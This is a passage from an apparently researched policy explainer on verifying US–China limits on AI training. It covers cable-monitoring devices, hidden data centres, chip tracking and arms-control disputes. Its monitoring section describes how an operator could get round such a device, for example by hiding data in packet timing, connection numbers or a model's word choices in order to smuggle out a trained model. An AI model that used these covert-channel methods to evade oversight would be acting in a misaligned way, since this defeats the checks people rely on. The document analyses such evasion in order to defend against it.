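Chinese officials would worry that a monitoring device made by an American company for Chinese data centres could steal secrets or sabotage the chips, while American officials would worry that a Chinese company's device there would report compliance whatever the chips did.

The AI chips pose a similar problem. Ansari argues that a government with a specialised laboratory could alter individual chips but could not realistically alter thousands. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip of that type. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single inspection method could reliably rule out such tampering by a highly capable state.

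The two sides could publish the device's design, watch its production together, and take apart a random sample. To re-run training, they could divide control of a small data centre. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, while the inspected side would control the building and could block radio signals, search people as they left, and allow only the agreed results out.

That arrangement is still imperfect, because comparisons are most exact when inspectors use the same type of chip as the operator. American inspectors might have to rely on Huawei chips to check a Chinese training run. They could instead convert the program to run on American chips, but the results would match less exactly. They could also imitate the Chinese chip in software, but that may take about 10,000 times as much computation, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

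In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design that does not need a processor trusted by both sides. Their device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Each side would supply some of the device's processors and could watch what the other side's processors sent, using passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics. The inspectors would receive hashes of the traffic. The operator would receive a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so it could check that the device was not leaking its secrets.

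The operator might try to hide messages in the details of ordinary traffic, such as the numbers that identify a connection or the gaps between packets. The device would replace these numbers with random ones. To prevent either side from choosing them, each would commit to a secret number before either number was revealed, and the device would combine the two to generate the replacements. It would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, which would remove most messages hidden in their timing.

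Storing the records should be affordable. The paper's deliberately high estimate for a data centre with 100,000 chips is that the inspectors would store 200 million gigabytes of hashes a year and the operator would store about 1.3 billion gigabytes of original data. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

The researchers have run a simulation but have not built the device. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at the higher speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

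A more serious problem is that an operator could hide information in the AI's own answers. Models often choose among several possible words, and checks on those choices have to allow for small numerical differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could exploit this tolerance to leak about 40 million bits a second from a cluster of 200,000 chips. At that rate, smuggling out a secretly trained one-terabyte model would take less than three days. Making the AI's output exactly reproducible could prevent most of this leakage. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software intended to make this practical for a large commercial model.

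The device would also not stop a secret run inside the data centre. It would only make the results harder to take out, if the building had no hidden cable or transmitter. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as power measurements, to detect the run itself.

### What could inspectors use now?

Most of the verification methods that are ready to use need more access to the facility than those still in development. Ansari compares 20 hardware-related ways to monitor, verify or enforce AI rules. He considers several deployable in at least a basic form, including physical inspections, power meters, cloud companies' usage records, reporting requirements and export controls. He considers programs that distinguish training from other computing work ready only where the operator cooperates. In tests that Kimpson reviews, similar programs were 97% to 98% accurate in normal use, but one detected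 only 43% of training hidden by a method it had not encountered before.

The tools that would help most with a treaty among many states are further from being ready. They include chips that count their own operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari estimates that the most important hardware would take six to eight years or more to develop and install widely. By then, 2032 at the earliest, chip production may have spread to more countries and become harder to control. The ratings are his own judgment, based on published research, so secret government work could be further ahead.

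Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding separate security processors to existing chips. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, although they expect most verification methods to need years of research. In the meantime, they mainly suggest using physical access in place of the missing technology. Seven of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

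One fairly simple option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection would have enough capacity to send text to customers, but not enough for ordinary large-scale training across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the operator's code.

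The limit would work better for a high threshold than a low one. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without using the slow connection. Developers are also learning to train across slower connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents.

If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, they can require the operator to switch the chips off, and can then check that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the reliable fallback for declared facilities and concludes that a combination of existing proposals would probably be sufficient there. This is technically plausible but expensive, since governments would be switching off chips that companies use for ordinary business. The conclusion also depends on the parties carrying out the measures properly,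 and the paper does not examine how the United States and China would check this in each other's territory.

With current methods, the two countries could probably verify a limit near 10²⁷ FLOP at declared facilities if they allowed continuous inspections. Verifying a limit of 10²⁴ with similar confidence would require them to keep many chips switched off or accept much closer scrutiny of ordinary work. Neither arrangement would reveal a data centre that a government had successfully hidden.

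### What would governments and companies have to reveal?

The evidence most useful for verifying a training run is also the most valuable to a rival. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's draft treaty would require the developer to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all its code and data. The staff could also request copies of the model during and after training. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the facility, but they could remember a clever training method and describe it to a competitor.

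A list of a country's data centres could help an enemy choose targets, and records of their use could reveal military or intelligence work. Baker and colleagues consider the centres' locations less sensitive than the models and code, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

A fixed test that produced only a pass or fail could limit what inspectors learn about the model. But an operator that knew the test could prepare for it, and the test might miss an unexpected kind of cheating. Human experts could follow up on suspicious results, although each new question might reveal more about the model. AI inspectors could eventually do the same work and then have their memories erased, but both countries would first have to trust the AI, which would be difficult if either had built it.

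Even hashes can reveal information. If each hash covered only a few words of a model's answer, inspectors could hash likely phrases and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could identify an answer of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing more text at a time would solve the problem, but inspectors would then have to re-run more work for every check.

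### Should the inspectors come from a rival or an international body?

Inspectors from a rival government would have the strongest reason to look for cheating, but also to steal secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the choice of inspectors affects the security risk and whether a verification system is politically acceptable.

Under a bilateral treaty, each side would only have to convince the other that its declarations were accurate. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons on this basis. The two parties to an AI treaty could agree on special procedures for a few sites and use their own intelligence to decide where to look more closely. Other countries would have no right to see the results.

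An international body could give all members the same report, and a company might be more willing to admit inspectors who did not work for its main competitor's government. But Baker and colleagues warn that such a body could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. Members could share intelligence with it but might hold back anything that revealed their sources. Baker and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to interview staff.

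Smaller countries could instead rely on the rivalry between the United States and China, since each would want to catch the other cheating. This works less well if both want to exceed the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would share information about declared training runs with both governments. If the two governments quietly agreed to overlook each other's violations, India or Brazil would need its own inspectors, or an international body with independent access, to find out.

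## Can undeclared data centres be found?

Governments can probably find a very large data centre that nobody has tried to hide, but they cannot be confident of finding a small one, or a large one that a capable state wants to conceal. This limits what inspections of declared facilities can prove, because a government could open every declared site to inspectors and carry out a forbidden training run somewhere else. Baker and colleagues therefore treat showing that declared computing followed the rules and showing that no large-scale undeclared computing took place as two separate verification tasks.

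In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide enforcement into three jobs. Governments must prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure new chips go into monitored facilities, and find existing chips outside those facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the computation needed for dangerous training falls.

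How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit. At the training speed assumed earlier for declared facilities, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷.

### Owners are easier to trace than buildings

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

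They use that million as a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, not as evidence that one exists. But a million chips as fast as H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, so the gap in the records is large even compared with the loosest proposed limit.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the chips, about 3 million, to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a broader search of public data, found more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up 10–20% of the total. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power.

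Public evidence can reveal a good deal about a data centre that researchers already know about. For a site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* combines satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, and regulatory filings. It estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of power for computers and the computing capacity of about 199,000 H100s. But its identification of Google DeepMind as the user is a guess, and the images cannot show what the chips are computing.

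### What satellite images can show

States can look for undeclared data centres using national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that let them check on another state without entering its territory. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, but can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

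A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

The best evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small number, and the program's success with large sites doesn't establish how many ordinary buildings it would wrongly flag across a whole country. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms.

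Electricity records could help analysts narrow these down, but they cannot identify an AI facility without other evidence. Data centres use power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and most data centres do not do AI work.

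All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a wealthy and determined state. They suggest that searching for data centres might work if a violation required more than about 50,000 chips in one place, but they doubt that violations will continue to require so many in one place. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such clusters in different places might be able to share one training run. Even if this cost 30% more, a government that badly wanted the model could afford it.

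MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, allows at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, far fewer than any of these methods can detect. The smallest site that satellites reliably reveal is about 600 times that size. Enforcement against small clusters would have to rely on declarations, sales records and informants.

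The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, it comes from a single study based on open sources. Intelligence agencies or a larger research effort might be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that deliberate concealment has not been studied enough. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal and commercial obstacles or objections based on sovereignty. The lack of any model of mutual checking between the United States and China matters even more for undeclared sites than for declared ones, because Chinese officials would do most of the searching in China and Washington would have to judge whether they had searched properly.

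### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart think governments should concentrate on tracking chips and search for secret data centres as a supplement. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC alone makes about 90% of them, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its installation in a monitored data centre. The parties would normally refuse to transfer chips anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory whose output inspectors could not track.

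If tracking worked perfectly, governments would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty took effect. Each party would declare its existing chips, and inspectors would count and monitor them. A hidden site could keep the chips it already had but could not obtain more.

The initial count would be the hard part, because nobody has kept a central register of the millions of chips already sold. Even a count that covered 99% of the 20.2 million chips would miss about 200,000. If these were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months.

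Chips could eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay before each answer would show the farthest it could be from that server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could use another device to impersonate the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that it would take at least two years to develop chips that could resist such tampering by a leading state. The separate security processors they propose for older chips could be ready sooner, but engineers would have to find those chips before installing the processors.

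Like any control on chips, tracking depends on the cooperation of supplier countries. Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, for the next few years, a plant able to make frontier AI chips will remain too large and complex to build secretly.

### Why detection gets harder every year

Better algorithms would bring dangerous training within reach of more countries and also let it fit into smaller sites. Better chips need less electricity for the same work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart cited estimates that each year algorithms became about three times as efficient and chips did about 1.6 times as much work per watt. Epoch AI projects that computing capacity per megawatt at the Omaha site will grow about 2.7-fold by the third quarter of 2028, which implies a similar rate for hardware.

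Suppose a dangerous training run now needs 100,000 H100s, which use about 100 megawatts. If both trends continued, the same run would need:

| Years later | H100-equivalents | Power with the original chips | Power with new chips each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 33 MW | 21 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 11 MW | 4 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 4 MW | 1 MW |

With new chips, the power needed would fall below 10 megawatts in about a year and a half. Chip tracking could keep new hardware out of hidden sites, but that would delay the drop below 10 megawatts by only seven or eight months, because better algorithms account for most of the decline. Scher and Thiergart warn that algorithms could improve even faster if AI systems take over more of the research.

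This also weakens the case for a one-time search. A cluster of 4,000 chips might be too small to matter when a state joins the treaty but large enough for a dangerous training run three years later. Governments would have to search again each time they lowered the limit, or make their first search cover sites far below the initial limit.

Restricting research on better algorithms could slow the decline, and MIRI's draft would impose such restrictions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, including some aimed at covert projects. How much time a research ban would gain is unknown, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question for future work.

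### How soon must a violation come to light?

There are few published estimates of the chance of finding a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten give none, because the chance depends on what intelligence agencies can do in secret. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

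The longer a training run takes, the more time intelligence agencies have to discover the site before it ends. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they have a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden site with 100,000 H100s. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP there would take about nine and a half months, so they would have a 63% chance of discovering the site before the run ended. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take three days, and their chance would be about 1%. They might also notice the site during construction, which would raise both probabilities.

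*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a government would have to find a violation and respond before the violator caught up. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI systems, but both keep adding computing power. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of pause, it would take only 5.74 months, because it would have far more computing power.

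When there is less time to respond to cheating, monitoring must be more intensive to deter it. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the cost of that monitoring exceeds what a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Even at the beginning, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

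Gan's figures are illustrative. They are based on assumptions, such as computing power doubling every six months, and are not estimates of the actual chance of detection. But they suggest that a treaty would last longer if it limited the production of new chips as well as their use.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires inspectors to install special verification hardware, which they can do only in data centres they know about.

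### Which methods need the host's consent?

| Method | Whose consent it needs | Smallest unhidden site it can find | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Informants and intercepted messages | None | Unclear | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |
| Aircraft and drones | Host state | About 10,000, sometimes 1,000 | See only the outside of a building |
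| Electricity records | Host state and power companies | About 100,000, sometimes 1,000 | Other industries also use power steadily |
| Staff interviews and non-public records | Host state | Unclear | Small sites leave few witnesses or documents |
| Ground sensors | Host state | Not suited to searching | Can only help confirm a suspicion |

Satellites can therefore be used to check any country, but they work well only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at finding a concealed data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective at finding one of 10,000. Inspectors usually need the host country's help to find smaller sites or settle a suspicion. This also applies to challenge inspections, which one party requests at short notice because it suspects another. A state can consent to these inspections in advance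 by joining a treaty that provides for them.

The United States and China could give each other that consent, but only for their own territory. If American analysts saw a suspicious building in a country outside the treaty, the United States could watch it from above and press that country's government for an explanation, but would have no right to enter. Many lawful data centres may end up in such countries. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* notes that American developers can wait years for electricity and grid connections in some parts of the United States, and asks whether these delays will push a meaningful share of construction abroad.

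Chip tracking also needs help from third countries. CNAS (2025), a Washington research centre, describes how Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. Singapore's police could make the arrests because the suspects were within their jurisdiction.

The lower the limit on training, the more governments must take part in the search. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP mainly concerns sites with around 100,000 H100s, and two states with good satellites could look for these almost anywhere, provided the sites were not hidden. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100s could break the limit within a month, and satellites cannot reliably distinguish such a site from a supermarket. The parties would then need power records, staff and access for inspectors in every country that could host one. Each state that joined would also need an initial count of its chips, which would be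 harder if it joined late, after years of untracked imports.

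## How have arms treaties settled disputed facts?

Satellites and inspectors can give one government evidence that another has cheated, but the accused government can still deny it. Under two-party arms treaties, governments usually take these disputes to a joint commission, where officials from both sides meet in private. Treaties with many members usually rely on an international inspectorate. It reports to a board or council of member states, which can vote on whether a country has broken the rules.

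| Dispute | Charge | Main evidence | Who judged it | How long it took | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Soviet radar broke limits on missile defence | Satellite images | Nobody | 6 years, 1983–89 | Soviet admission and promise to dismantle it |
| Soviet nuclear tests | Explosions above 150 kilotons | Distant seismic sensors | Nobody, though scientists argued about it | 8 years of talks, 1982–90 | Joint measurements and new checks |
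| 9M729 missile | Russian missile with a forbidden range | Secret US intelligence | Nobody | 6 years, 2013–19 | US withdrawal and the end of the treaty |
| Syria | Government forces used chemical weapons | Investigators' reports on each attack | Inspectorate, then member states | 3 years from attack to finding, nearly 8 to acceptance | Cooperation from a new government |
| Iran | Undeclared nuclear material | Traces of uranium | Board of member states | 7 years to a finding | Unresolved in November 2026 |

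These five disputes are well known because governments argued about them in public, so they aren't evidence of how often each kind of treaty settles a complaint. Joint commissions may have resolved many smaller problems without outsiders hearing about them. The accused states also differ in power. In all three bilateral cases, the United States accused the Soviet Union or Russia, its equal in nuclear weapons. The accused in the multilateral cases, Syria and Iran, are much weaker, though Russia and China supported both. A difference in outcome could be due to the accused state's power as easily as to the form of the treaty.

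### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. It required large early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because an inland network could help defend the whole country. In July 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reports that the American representative, General Richard Ellis, raised it with his Soviet counterpart at the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body in Geneva. Soviet officials replied that the radar would track objects in space, a purpose the treaty allowed. American analysts concluded that it could not do that job.

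Both sides agreed that the radar existed and where it was, but they disagreed about its purpose, and the commission had no power to rule on that. Each government provided information voluntarily and could keep repeating its position. In an August 1988 statement published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1988), the US government complained that it had pressed the Soviet Union for more than five years. The governments had also chosen to make little use of the commission. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played it down between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made useful talks there harder.

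Some Soviet officials already knew the charge was true, so more evidence would not have persuaded Moscow. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev admitted that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. He also wrote that the Americans had received many explanations about space and were disputing them.

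A review of the treaty broke up in August 1988 when the Soviet side refused to dismantle the radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, and threatened to call it a material breach.

The two governments also looked for a bargain. Soviet officials had considered, as a last resort, dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed turning the site into a space centre. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* favoured letting the Soviet Union salvage some of its investment for other uses, along with a joint statement on the treaty.

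In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty. He also called it a strategic blunder, because it had made Washington wary of further agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

### Measuring nuclear tests together

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Both countries observed it for years without ratifying it. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, based mainly on readings from distant seismic sensors.

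Seismic sensors measure the size of the waves an explosion sends through the earth, and scientists use a formula to convert that size into an explosive yield. The United States based its formula on its own tests in Nevada, where the rock weakens the waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced a stronger signal in Kazakhstan.

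An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a tenfold increase in yield raises the seismic magnitude by 0.8, and the rock in Kazakhstan adds another 0.3 to every explosion. An analyst using the Nevada formula would overestimate each yield by a factor of:

10^(0.3 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 2.4

A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 360.

Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, corrected for this from a distance. They calculated yields from waves that travel along the earth's surface, used the results to recalibrate the formula for waves that pass through its interior, and confirmed a large bias. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that ignoring the difference in geology had led to false claims of Soviet cheating.

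These results did not end the dispute. A government that wanted to keep testing had a reason to prefer that the facts stay in doubt. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the remaining uncertainty and presented it as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring.

In August and September 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They used a hydrodynamic method, in which a sensing cable is placed in the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed shows the size of the explosion. Unlike a seismic measurement, the result doesn't depend on the rock between the test site and a sensor thousands of kilometres away.

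The experiment could also improve measurements from a distance. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) describe recording the Soviet test at four seismic stations within 750 kilometres. Once scientists had an independent measurement of one explosion's yield, they could use it to check their formulas for that site.

The governments then agreed on new verification rules that included both methods, with seismic monitoring of every test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. They also agreed for the first time to share data about their testing programmes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Better relations at the end of the Cold War probably helped too, since without them neither government would have let the other's scientists near a live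 bomb.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From 2013 the United States complained to Russia about a new missile, but did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied any violation throughout.

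The American case rested on two sets of flight tests. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested it at shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed missiles intended for ships or aircraft to be flown long distances from a fixed test launcher, so the United States had to show that both sets of tests used the same missile. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that proving this would require secret intelligence, such as intercepts of the data that missiles transmit in flight.

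Publishing that intelligence could have shown Russia how to block its collection. The United States reportedly shared some of it with European allies and gave Russia the dates and coordinates of tests. Russia replied that all its tests of ground-launched missiles at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the limit. According to VOA, the director of an independent project on Russian nuclear forces thought the United States could have only indirect evidence.

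The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving anything. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union, also took part in the 2016 meeting, according to CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*. Having five governments present instead of two did not help settle the dispute, because nobody on the commission had the power to decide it.

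A commentary in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show the missile to American experts under procedures the commission would work out. The experts could estimate its range from features such as fuel tank size, without seeing unrelated secrets. Russia later offered an inspection, but the fact-checking site Polygraph reports that Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. An American official said that looking at it would not "confirm the distance that missile can travel". At a briefing in Moscow, Russian officers put the range at 480 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, which ended it.

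The American objection was reasonable, because Russia could have chosen which missile to show and no inspection could recreate the earlier tests. But the two governments never agreed, as they had in 1988, on a measurement that might have answered the question. They may not have wanted the treaty enough to try. Coats thought Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained while quietly building illegal missiles, and the United States had begun research on a similar missile of its own.

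### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged poison gas attacks. The convention has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW investigators confirmed several later attacks but had no authority to name the perpetrators. In 2015 the OPCW and the United Nations set up a joint team with that authority. The team usually blamed the Syrian military, according to The Trench, a website on disarmament. In November 2017, after the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the UN Security Council.

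Russia has no veto in the OPCW. At a special session in June 2018, Britain proposed that the organisation itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Members rejected five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes, before voting on the proposal. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records 82 votes in favour and 24 against. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, counts 26 abstentions.

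Opponents of Britain's proposal, including India, South Africa, Russia and China, thought members would have to amend the convention before the OPCW could assign responsibility, while supporters thought the convention already allowed it. Iran said the convention gave the OPCW no such right. Russia said only the Security Council could assign responsibility, which would have preserved Russia's veto. Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), in *Explanation of Vote*, called the decision politicised and without legal basis. The dispute then moved to the OPCW's budget, which its council failed to agree on that October. The full membership passed a budget in November by 99 votes to 27.

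In April 2020 the new investigation team reported that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine against the village of Lataminah in March 2017. When the council voted to act on the report that July, only Russia, China and Iran voted against doing so, according to Rappler. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, a punishment the OPCW had never used before. President Bashar al-Assad's government did not accept the team's authority.

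Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and two months later the new authorities accepted the team's mandate. By March 2026 the team had published four reports that blamed Syrian forces and one that blamed the Islamic State group, according to the OPCW (2026). Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reports that inspectors then found undeclared weapons with the new government's help. The discovery supported the OPCW's long-standing view that Syria's 2013 declaration was incomplete. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW suspects that there were about 100 more. Members restored Syria's voting rights by consensus in July 2026.

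Syria's cooperation came too late to preserve some of the evidence. In January 2026, inspectors arrived near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and had reportedly ended up at a local scrapyard.

### Iran's undeclared uranium

In 2018, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began investigating traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. On 12 June 2025, its board of 35 states voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month.

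The IAEA's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the board put this off three times. It finally voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

Iran denies any violation and says it has refused inspectors access because of the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Its ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In a note published by the Iranian news agency Mehr, Iran's mission in Vienna also argued that the inspection agreement has no rules for wartime. The war may explain why inspectors cannot enter a bombed facility, but not the uranium traces they had been asking about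 for years before the first attack.

The Security Council is unlikely to act. After the IAEA's board reported Iran in 2006, the council demanded that Iran halt some nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when Iran refused. This time Russia and China, which can both veto sanctions, have condemned the referral, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility".

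The agency now knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the finding. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% before the June 2025 attacks, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other nuclear facility. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Iran says inspections cannot resume until the United States lifts its military threat.

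The timing doesn't prove that the board's vote caused the attack. But governments that expect a finding to help justify military action against them have a reason to stop cooperating before inspectors reach that finding.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request challenge inspections to settle disputes like these, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor has any member requested the convention's formal investigation of alleged chemical weapons use. The OPCW's staff cannot start either procedure themselves.

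OPCW members have preferred missions designed for each occasion, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, over challenge inspections. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes requesting one as "uncharted territory", even after a 2018 attack on the town of Douma had killed 43 people. Preparations for inspections are also incomplete. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had not specified which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

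Nobody has used the procedure, perhaps because the threat of an inspection discourages cheating. Governments may also fear the embarrassment of finding nothing, or revealing how their spies learned about a site. The record doesn't show which of these reasons apply. AI proposals that copy the procedure would therefore rely on something no state has tested in a real dispute.

### Joint commissions and inspectorates compared

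A two-party commission has no judge, so either side can block a conclusion indefinitely. But the two governments can design a measurement or make a deal without anyone else's approval. The United States and the Soviet Union could open their test sites to each other in 1988 because doing so put only their own secrets at risk.

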